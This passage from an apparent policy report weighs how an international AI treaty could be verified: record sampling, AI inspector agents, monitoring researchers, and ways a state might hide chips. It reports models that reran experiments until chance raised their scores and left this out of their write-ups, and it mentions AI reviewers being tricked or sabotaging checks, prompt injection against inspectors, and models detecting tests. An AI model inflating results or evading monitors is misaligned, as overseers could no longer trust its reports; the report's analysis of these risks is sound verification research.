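| Samples checked | Chance if 1% are illicit | Chance if 0.1% are illicit | Chance if 0.01% are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 samples work as well for a billion records as for a million. Sampling therefore takes little work even at the largest data centers, but the same small fraction of the records represents more computing there.

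Suppose the owner of 200,000 H100-equivalents secretly uses 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, for training. At 40 percent utilization, those 200 would need almost five months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If they also produced 0.1 percent of the records, inspectors who checked 20 random records a day would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the run before it finished. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute tenfold, the run would take two weeks, and inspectors would have to check 200 records a day for the same chance of catching it.

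The formula rests on three assumptions:

- **The samples are random.** Inspectors must choose them after the owner has committed to the records, and the owner must be unable to predict the choice.
- **The records are complete.** If a job leaves no record, no number of samples will find it.
- **The check is reliable.** If it recognizes only half of the illicit jobs it examines, the 95 percent chance falls to 78 percent.

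Sampling may eventually work without the sealed environment if owners use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show mathematically that a job ran as declared without revealing the data to anyone. These proofs are very slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a fairly small language model. But inspectors would need proofs for only a sample of requests, and Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests had broken the rules. Proofs for frontier models would take much more computation.

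### Why a hidden cheater is easier to deter

Cankaya's case for sampling depends on the cheater wanting to stay hidden. A state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply has to succeed every time, because one confirmed violation exposes it, whereas an open cheater can attack the monitoring system repeatedly and loses nothing when an attack fails. Inspectors can deter a state that wants to stay hidden without finding every illicit job, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by what the state would lose if caught is larger than its expected gain.

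If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 10 percent should be enough to deter it. If a government thought a secret AGI would give it a decisive advantage worth 1,000 units, the same penalty wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The monitor could then warn other states, but they would have to stop the project by other means.

The argument also depends on the cheater being a government or company that cares about the consequences. One commenter on Cankaya's paper pointed out that an AI model pursuing its own goals through permitted channels might not care about them. Its traffic could match every hash and reproduce perfectly, because the owner did run the declared model.

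### AI inspector agents and false alarms

Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, too many for people to read even if the owners allowed it. An ordinary program can check whether a job came from an approved model. Deciding whether a conversation helped someone do something forbidden takes judgment, so Cankaya suggests inspector agents, which are language models that would examine the records inside the sealed environment and return a verdict.

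Hausenloy and Li built a prototype inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads measurements such as power use, memory use and temperature, judges whether a job was training or inference and how large the model was, and reports its confidence and evidence. In another prototype, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files but can answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", which limits how much it can leak. Such agents would have to resist prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the text a model reads in order to manipulate it.

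In the comments on Cankaya's paper, one reader objected that inspector agents would raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade inspectors to disregard them. Another added that a cheater wouldn't need to avoid the samples, because inspectors would learn from the false alarms to ignore anomalies. This would undermine the case for deterrence, which depends on one detection being enough.

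The objection is serious even if the agents are quite accurate. If 0.1 percent of jobs are illicit, a day's 3,000 samples will contain about three of them. An agent that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent jobs will raise about 30 false alarms a day, so at most one alarm in eleven will be genuine. After a few months of this, inspectors might well stop looking closely.

Cankaya's paper anticipates part of this, warning that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, and that deterrence would weaken if a cheater could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn what typically causes false alarms. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ended in a finding of error or malice. The paper doesn't specify what those investigations would be. The second commenter replied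 that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any such procedure can achieve.

Inspectors could recheck a suspicious job with a different agent, because the owner has to keep the data. As in the search for undeclared sites, this helps only if the two agents make different mistakes. They may make the same ones, because language models are often trained on similar data.

The objection matters more for some rules than for others. At a site that may run only approved models, inspectors can compare a rerun's output with the original and don't need an agent's opinion. Rules about what people may do with an approved model are much harder to check this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests running classifiers on the prompts, tool use and outputs of all inference to look for restricted research. Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests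 a day, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one request in a million would raise 17,000 false alarms a day.

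## Monitoring researchers, code and AI-run research

A monitor can learn less from chips when a dangerous project needs fewer of them, and researchers keep lowering the number needed. If that continues, an authority that watched only chips would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry that an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produced today's leading models, might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it. Their draft therefore also restricts research, and someone has to verify that researchers comply.

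### How much compute a new idea takes

Limits on chips alone might slow research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. To see how much, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage of training. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

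About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, and about two-thirds needed less than 16, the largest cluster the treaty draft leaves unregistered. A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of them. The experiments behind the transformer took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s at 40 percent utilization could repeat in under two hours.

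A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for large-scale training, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, so the research used more compute than they show. But researchers with few chips could run those chips for longer and abandon weak ideas sooner, so a cap would probably have blocked less research than the figures suggest. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

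The main reply is that ideas have to work at scale, and many that succeed in a small model fail in a large one. Barnett mostly counted the first experiments, not the later, larger ones that confirmed them. The computation used in those first experiments also rose about 2.5-fold a year, leaving aside innovations that took almost none. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the treaty draft bans training. But the trend comes from years when the leading companies had plenty of chips, and scarcity might push researchers toward ideas that take less computation to test.

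Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a project that lost 90 percent of its research compute would still progress at 35 percent of its former speed, and it could return to full speed with 6.6 times as much labor. The formula may not hold for such large changes, but it suggests why the supply of researchers matters.

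### How many people an authority would have to watch

The answer depends on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher and colleagues collected rough estimates:

| Definition | Number of people |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About a million |
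| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

If each inspector did 200 interviews a year, interviewing everyone on the list twice a year would take 50 inspectors for the staff of the top companies and 700 for the conference attendees, which is affordable. A list of ten million people would take 100,000 inspectors. The narrow lists would work only if the people on them are hard to replace.

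A ban would also reduce the number of people doing this research. Aaron Scher, the treaty draft's first author, guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminal penalties and stigma would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the compute needed for a given capability would take ten years, rather than one, to fall to a third. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the people who carried on might be the most committed and would try the best ideas first.

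### Finding secret projects

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that restricted research has stopped, chosen with three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project, an established AI company, and academics working without permission.

| Group | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, lie detection, sting operations, public orders from leaders to comply |
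| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, secure workplaces, record-keeping, signed statements from staff, review of research plans, review before publication, education of researchers, tests for unexplained gains in capability, monitoring of chip design tools, monitoring of chip factories |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training for new methods, checks of training data, classifiers on inference, classification of workloads, chips that run only approved models |
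| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing models that can do AI research, stopping such models from spreading, keeping algorithms and data secret |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful tools against secret projects. A whistleblower program covers anyone who works on a project or comes across it, and AI has little or no role in it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government hiding an AGI project won't pay penalties to a foreign regulator, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Scher also suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family.

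Such a program fails when staff are loyal to their employer, afraid to speak up, or few in number. Even in a democracy, an employee who speaks up may expect to lose their job. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show how risky it is to leave safety to the companies.

Interviews would cover known researchers and the officials who would have to know about a secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview facility staff. A researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the researcher would then have to reveal a state secret in front of that government. AI could help if someone developed a better lie detector. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, although scientists have not established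 that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

A mediocre lie detector would mostly flag honest people. If 50 of 10,000 researchers worked on a secret project, and a test caught 80 percent of liars but wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else, it would flag 40 guilty people and 995 innocent ones. Inspectors could use it to decide whom to question again, but not to accuse anyone.

Research also leaves records, because people need to write down their ideas and results. An international judge could issue warrants to search for these records. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice that a member state can't refuse, but no state has ever requested one. Police could also run stings, posing as a secret project that wants to hire researchers or rent chips. Even a few stings might make researchers suspicious of genuine offers.

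### Auditors and AI reviewers inside companies

After an agreement, a company such as OpenAI could still sell access to existing models, but it would employ many of the people best able to build better ones. Scher proposes stationing full-time auditors at such companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

In a recent pilot, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.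 METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Although Anthropic cooperated, much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

OpenAI announced a program of "embedded assessors" in November 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that only two of the four outside organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement. A treaty auditor under those restrictions could easily miss a forbidden project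 in the same building, so governments would have to guarantee auditors private conversations with any employee.

A few auditors can't read everything thousands of engineers write, so Scher would have an AI screen it. The AI would read all the code at a high-risk organization, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so that the auditors wouldn't learn the organization's other secrets.

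This works only if inspectors can be sure that the AI sees all the code. An engineer could develop an idea on a personal laptop, so Scher also lists monitoring software and secure workplaces without personal devices. The company's engineers might also find wording that tricks the AI, or the AI might sabotage the check.

The reviewer also needs good judgment, especially because nobody has yet defined restricted research precisely. Current models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks differ from code review, but deciding whether an unfamiliar method advances general capabilities calls for similar judgment.

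In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a less ambitious check on the same companies. Each company would log all its computing, and a mix of AI and people would label each job as capabilities research or something else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. They admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply and that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think additional measures could keep the error at about 6 percent.

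An error of that size might be acceptable in an agreement to slow research down, but it is much too large for a ban. A company that had a million H100-equivalents and hid 6 percent of their use could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours.

Some of Scher's other mechanisms are simpler. Several employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that no restricted research was under way. This would take little effort, but a company that was good at cheating would get the signatures anyway. Evaluators could also test a company's models for improvements that its approved methods don't explain. A surprising score would justify an investigation but couldn't prove a violation, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

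### Classifiers on what people ask AI to do

Scher would also have classifiers screen all inference for restricted research, because a researcher can hand much of the work to a model. The classifiers would cover every user of a monitored model, the great majority of whom have nothing to do with AI research. AI companies already use classifiers to block some dangerous requests, so adding restricted research would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier had read everything would be much harder.

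Users can disguise their requests, for instance by describing an experiment on language models as a problem in statistics. Companies also promise some customers not to keep their data. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company's logs contain no transcripts for those customers, so a reviewer could not read their conversations later.

The treaty draft's check for unapproved techniques in declared training runs might be harder to evade. A secret group could develop an idea on a few hidden chips, but testing it at scale on a large declared cluster would risk exposure. Scher considers this check one of the most valuable mechanisms on the list, though it has no effect on a group with its own large hidden cluster.

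Scher would also consider letting chips run only approved models, which would remove the need to read every conversation. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, and it has a poor record.

### When AI does the research

All the methods aimed at people assume that a project needs skilled people. AI could remove that need, but it is unclear how soon. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a technique for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method developed by people that neither model had seen.

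Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them better scores, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training, still failed to match the human method.

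Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, from November, similarly reports that all five models tested fell below the target on a set of 25 machine learning research challenges. But AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do the research alone. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have increased its research compute. The tests may also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

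AI will therefore reduce the number of people a secret project needs well before it can replace all of them. In the earlier example of a secret site with 50 workers, replacing 45 of them with AI would cut the chance that someone reports the site within a year from 64 to 10 percent. Once AI can do all of the research, monitors will have nobody to interview, bribe or arrest except whoever started the project. Scher points out that such a project would need only unmonitored chips and a copy of a capable model.

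AI-run research might not need many chips. If 3,000 GPU-hours were enough for one discovery, 16 GPUs could provide them in eight days. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for their experiments. But in the formula Tadepalli uses, extra labor can replace missing compute. A project could add that labor by copying AI researchers, which is far easier than recruiting human ones.

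AI-run research in declared data centers would be easier to monitor than human research. Epoch AI's staff read the transcripts of the models' work and learned that the models had knowingly inflated their scores. Human researchers rarely leave such a complete record. Monitoring AI-run research would also face fewer legal obstacles. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research as secret in the United States would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken. Inspecting what an AI does raises fewer objections than inspecting people, although the record often includes a person's prompts.

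This advantage disappears outside declared facilities, so the last group in Scher's list aims to keep capable models away from secret projects. An agreement could forbid new models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 percent of their training data and requiring low scores on research tests. The tests couldn't rule out hidden ability, and the rule would come too late for the models that already speed up research at Anthropic. Governments would have to rely on companies to protect the files of those existing models, and Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state. Secret algorithms may be even harder to protect, since an important one can be short enough for a departing employee to remember.

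## How a determined state could hide a project

A government that signed an agreement but secretly kept building AGI would need unregistered chips, somewhere to run them, and staff who kept quiet. Analysts have rated several ways of getting these. The ratings are based on judgment because no such agreement exists and no state has yet had to hide a data center from its inspectors.

### Hoarding chips before monitoring begins

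Chips are easiest to hide before anyone starts counting them. Once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a secret stock is hard to enlarge, so a state that saw an agreement coming would buy early. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a stock of 10,000 costs about $310 million, which many governments could afford.

Chip smuggling into China is the best evidence of how well chips can be hidden. Epoch AI estimates that the flow tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. However, these smugglers were hiding from American officials, and selling the chips inside China is legal. If China joined an agreement, it could find and register many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to comply, or use them for a secret project if it wanted to cheat.

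Hoarding chips leaves lasting records with sellers, shippers and customs offices, so catching a repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. In the Super Micro case, one customer was buying far more servers than it could store or use, according to the indictment. Another order, worth $120 million, was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still lists its chips among those allegedly smuggled. But old records may not help locate the chips. An investigator might learn in 2028 that 10,000 chips vanished in 2026 and still not know where they are.

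Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million chips that nobody can account for as an approximate ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

### Using many small sites

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips. It would draw about 6 MW, about what 5,500 American homes use. Twenty of these clusters could together do the work of a data center with 100,000 chips. They think a state could easily pay for this even if splitting up the chips raised the cost of training by 30 percent.

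MIRI is much more optimistic in its study of distributed training, and considers it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such a network secret. But the evader in that study keeps every site below the registration limit, which takes tens of thousands of sites. The evader Scher and Thiergart describe needs only 20, each of which would be a violation if found.

If each of the 20 sites has a 3 percent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is 46 percent. With 20,000 sites, that chance is 86 percent even if each site has only a one in ten thousand chance of exposure. A state with very small sites would therefore probably have some of them exposed, and would have to hope that nobody connected them to the rest. MIRI thinks a surprise inspection of one site might turn up evidence of the others.

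A project spread across small sites is hard to detect with satellites and power meters. It is easier to detect through whistleblowers and records that track each chip from one holder to the next, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that both would still work against such a project. Pooling many gaming GPUs would avoid AI chip tracking altogether, but MIRI considers this very easy to detect.

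### Disguising a site as something else

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a state is unlikely to hide a project under the sea, where it would be most exposed during construction and maintenance. They think it would be easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They rank underground sites, such as mines, between the two. This ranking is relative and doesn't measure how likely inspectors would be to find any of the sites.

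Military sites could also hide a project, because the state has an honest reason to keep foreigners out. Scher and Thiergart point out that a duty to declare every data center above 5 MW would cover computers that run classified networks. Armed forces also have their own power sources. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and a utility's records would not show any of them. Inspectors could offer to check only whether a building contained AI chips, without examining any data, but a government might still refuse to let them in.

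A state could also put undeclared chips inside a declared data center, where the power lines, cooling and deliveries already have an explanation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests checking these buildings for hidden rooms.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. They warn that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

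### Hosting the project outside the agreement

A member state could also move the work to a country that never signed. That country would have no duty to admit inspectors, so its refusal would break no promise and give little evidence of a hidden project. MIRI worries that researchers might also emigrate on their own, since even a few experts could make a big difference to a small program.

The treaty draft relies mainly on denying these hosts chips. Members would stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking machines, and would check that nobody abroad was using members' clusters for forbidden work. Citizens and companies of member states could not fund, teach, staff or equip banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses.

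This should work fairly well against a country that starts with few chips. MIRI thinks such a country would need many years of research to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. It works less well if a member has already shipped the country a hidden stock of chips. MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent for dealing with a state that pursues a dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

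One reader of a MIRI post asked what would stop a drug cartel from hiring defecting researchers and buying GPUs that had become useless. MIRI replied that the GPUs would still be in demand, because people could run existing models on monitored chips. It also expects researchers to face strong social pressure not to defect. That pressure would be weaker on researchers working for their own government, which could call the project patriotic and protect them from prosecution.

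### Obstructing and delaying inspectors

In September 1991, Iraqi forces surrounded a team of UN inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days to stop them from leaving with documents about Iraq's nuclear program. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the treaty draft's limit on training in about three days, so a similar delay would give it enough time. The draft's own procedure can take six days to get inspectors into a site.

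Delay also helps an AI project more than a nuclear one. In 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a Tehran workshop for months and renovated it in the meantime, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Computing leaves no such residue, so if the state had removed the chips, inspectors might find thick power cables and a large cooling system but no sign of what had been running.

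Teague and colleagues note that the harder a state works to keep monitors away, the more suspicion it creates. That suspicion isn't proof, because an innocent state with military secrets may behave in much the same way.

### What the missing chips could do

An author at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Missing as many as 500,000 would still be an achievement for the inspectors, because they would have found 97.5 percent of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

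At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs this much computation in a year of about 31.5 million seconds:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

Ten thousand of them perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a hundred times the draft's limit for a training run. The last column of the table uses the loosest limit in any of the proposals, 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Multiple of the draft's limit | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
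|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10²⁴ | 1 | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | About 120 | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | About 1,200 | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | About 6,200 | 2 months |

The guess covers every chip that slips through, so a single project would probably have only some of them. But 80 chips are enough to exceed the draft's limit within a year. Even if spreading 10,000 chips over several sites cut their computing power by 30 percent, they could still do more than 90 times as much computation as the limit allows.

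A state could exceed the limit and still be far from building AGI, since existing models had already exceeded it. Nobody knows whether 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times what DeepSeek-R1 took, would be enough for a dangerous system. A state that started with a stolen copy of a recent model would need much less compute. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could exceed the draft's limit on further training in seven hours.

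MIRI's author gives several reasons to worry less about the hidden chips. One is that chips wear out and a cheater couldn't replace them, though the author knows of no good estimate of how fast they fail. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, which surely overstates the damage, about 16 percent would fail each year, and a stock of 10,000 would shrink to about 4,200 in five years. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, each surviving chip could by then do what had taken 243 chips at the start.

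As chips wear out, a secret project loses effective computing capacity only if the limits on research hold. If those limits cut progress to a tenth of its old pace, each surviving chip would do the work of only 1.7 original chips after five years, and the stock as a whole would lose more than a quarter of its effective capacity. But the limits can't take away what people already know, so the project could still use its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on methods that were public before the agreement.

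Skilled staff are scarce too. The author guesses that frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped work, and keeping track of 500 people looks feasible. Losing those researchers would hurt a project that needed new ideas more than one that scaled up known methods, for which good engineers might be enough. The author assumed that AI was not yet driving progress in AI research, which METR's findings at Anthropic have since put in doubt.

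The longer a project lasts, the more likely a whistleblower is to expose it. If each of 50 workers has a 2 percent chance per year of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 95 percent. A state that could finish in a few months would face a much lower risk.

The author relies most heavily on fear of punishment. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they couldn't verify, which the author calls "verification at gunpoint". That would give states a strong reason to open their known data centers to inspection. It would do less to make them reveal hidden chips, because a government that had hidden them well wouldn't expect to be caught. Leaders who shared the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone would have little wish to build it, so the likely cheaters are governments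 that think the danger is exaggerated or that a rival is already cheating.

Together, these replies make a hidden stock less likely to lead to AGI. But even 10,000 chips could still break the limit within a year unless more than 99 percent of them disappeared.

The authority could run a supervised "shadow" project with a similar number of chips to estimate what a cheater might achieve. MIRI's author is undecided about this, because inspectors would be developing the technology they were supposed to stop, perhaps in pursuit of a rival that didn't exist.

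### How long past weapons programs stayed hidden

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts four clear cases of secret nuclear programs uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The table compares two of them with the biological weapons program that the Soviet Union secretly expanded after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

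| Program | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 15 years, despite Western suspicions | The defection of a senior scientist in 1989 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About a decade, until 1991 | Defeat in war, followed by intrusive inspections and information from a defector |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | About 17 years, until 2002 | An exiled opposition group, which revealed the main plant before it began operating |

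Iraq is the closest parallel to a monitor that checks only declared data centers. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors but missed secret work elsewhere on the same site. Allison and Herzog recount that this failure led to a new agreement, which gave inspectors broader powers in countries that accepted it.

People with inside knowledge helped expose all three programs, which supports paying and protecting whistleblowers. But exposing them took ten years or more. Iran's program was exposed in time because enriching uranium is slow and needs a large plant. A training run can finish in days or months, and a finished model is much easier to hide than a bomb.

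The Soviet case also suggests that a 2 percent yearly chance of a report from each worker is far too high for a police state. The program employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Even if it averaged only 10,000 over the 15 years, it had one such defection per 150,000 worker-years, whereas the 2 percent figure implies one report per 50 worker-years. Many of these people probably knew only a small part of the program, but that could also be true of technicians in a disguised data center.

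Physical evidence of a secret project can be inconclusive. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted this explanation for years.

The historical record probably makes hiding a program look harder than it is, because it contains only programs that somebody found. Allison and Herzog use their count of discoveries to support an assumption of about one secret attempt every 20 years. If some programs were never discovered, the true rate is higher.

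Inspectors and intelligence agencies can also wrongly conclude that a state has a secret program. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded five months later. Search teams then found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. American analysts had thought that aluminum tubes intended for rockets were parts for uranium centrifuges, and had trusted a defector who invented a story about mobile biological laboratories.

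Iraq's earlier deception had made its denials hard to believe. UN inspectors had been back for months and had reported no sign of a revived nuclear program, but their reports did not prevent the war. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI, because chips, generators and chillers all have innocent uses, and a state that had once hidden a cluster would have trouble proving that it had no others.

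### What AI adds to each side

AI already helps search for secret weapons programs. Allison and Herzog describe software that analyzes satellite images, looks for illicit purchases in trade and shipping data, and helps tell earthquakes from nuclear tests. AI can also help a state hide a project. It could reduce the staff the project needs and produce large numbers of consistent false records to mislead an inspector's software.

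Scher and Thiergart expect highly capable AI to defeat many of today's verification methods. The most serious attacks security planners now consider are roughly equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. With AI as good as human experts, a state might assign the equivalent of 100,000 people. Defenders could use the same AI to strengthen their software, but not to quickly replace hardware already built into millions of chips. A superintelligent AI might even find a new way to make advanced chips without using the monitored factories.

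Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest for nuclear weapons. It scores the ability to evade detection and the ability to detect, starting at 20 and 50, and subtracts the second from the first to get a gap, *G*. The chance of detecting a secret program is then:

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4*G*))

Detectors find a program 98 percent of the time if they are 10 points ahead and 12 percent of the time if they are 10 points behind.

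The model assumes that evasion improves smoothly with commercial AI while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments usually act after a crisis. If evasion doubles every three years in its early growth, the model predicts 0.17 undetected attempts per decade, and a large early investment in detection cuts that number almost to zero. If evasion doubles every seven months, the same investment only lowers the number from 0.40 to 0.39. If states also make more attempts when they think they will go undetected, the investment lowers it from 1.44 to 0.90.

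These results follow largely from the assumed growth rates. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. Nobody has measured either score, and it isn't clear that detectors start ahead for AI projects. Governments could get better evidence by having one team disguise a cluster of known size and another team search for it, both using the best AI available.

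## Whether the monitor must itself be a superhuman general AI

A determined state may outwit a monitor that is no smarter than the people and machines it watches. But making the monitor much smarter means building a superhuman general AI to stop everyone else from building one. Turchin calls this the main contradiction of AI safety, because AGI would have to exist and not exist at the same time. He sees three ways around it. The AI could be an extension of a human user with no aims of its own, a copy of a human mind, or a system that lacks general intelligence and gets its strength from data and other resources. He prefers the third.

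### The case that only a dangerous AI would be strong enough

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that safety alone is easy. A sponge is perfectly safe, but owning one doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later. If people knew an easy way to stop all such companies, they could use it now, without AI. They have no such way, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. They would therefore need an AI that could do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and such an AI would be too capable to be safe through weakness alone. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless it is designed with properties that prevent this and operators maintain them.

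He also doubts that anyone could give an AI only the useful part of an ability. The methods that let an AI drive red cars also let it drive blue ones. Similarly, a monitor that could break into a foreign data center to look for AGI could break in for other reasons, and one that could recognize a new training method could probably help develop it.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly argue that making Goertzel's Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. For example, the Nanny is instructed to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them. To follow this instruction, it would have to understand what billions of people value and apply that understanding to situations nobody had foreseen, which is already a large part of the friendly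 AI problem.

Goertzel replied that the difficulty depends on how the AI works. He expected the first AGI to have explicit goals that its builders could write down, and thought turning such a system into a Nanny would probably not be much of an issue. He conceded that it might be harder with an AI modeled closely on the human brain, whose builders would understand its inner workings poorly. Today's leading models are closer to this harder case. Developers shape their behavior through training and can't read or edit a list of their goals. This makes Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection stronger now than in 2012.

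### The case that narrow AI would be enough

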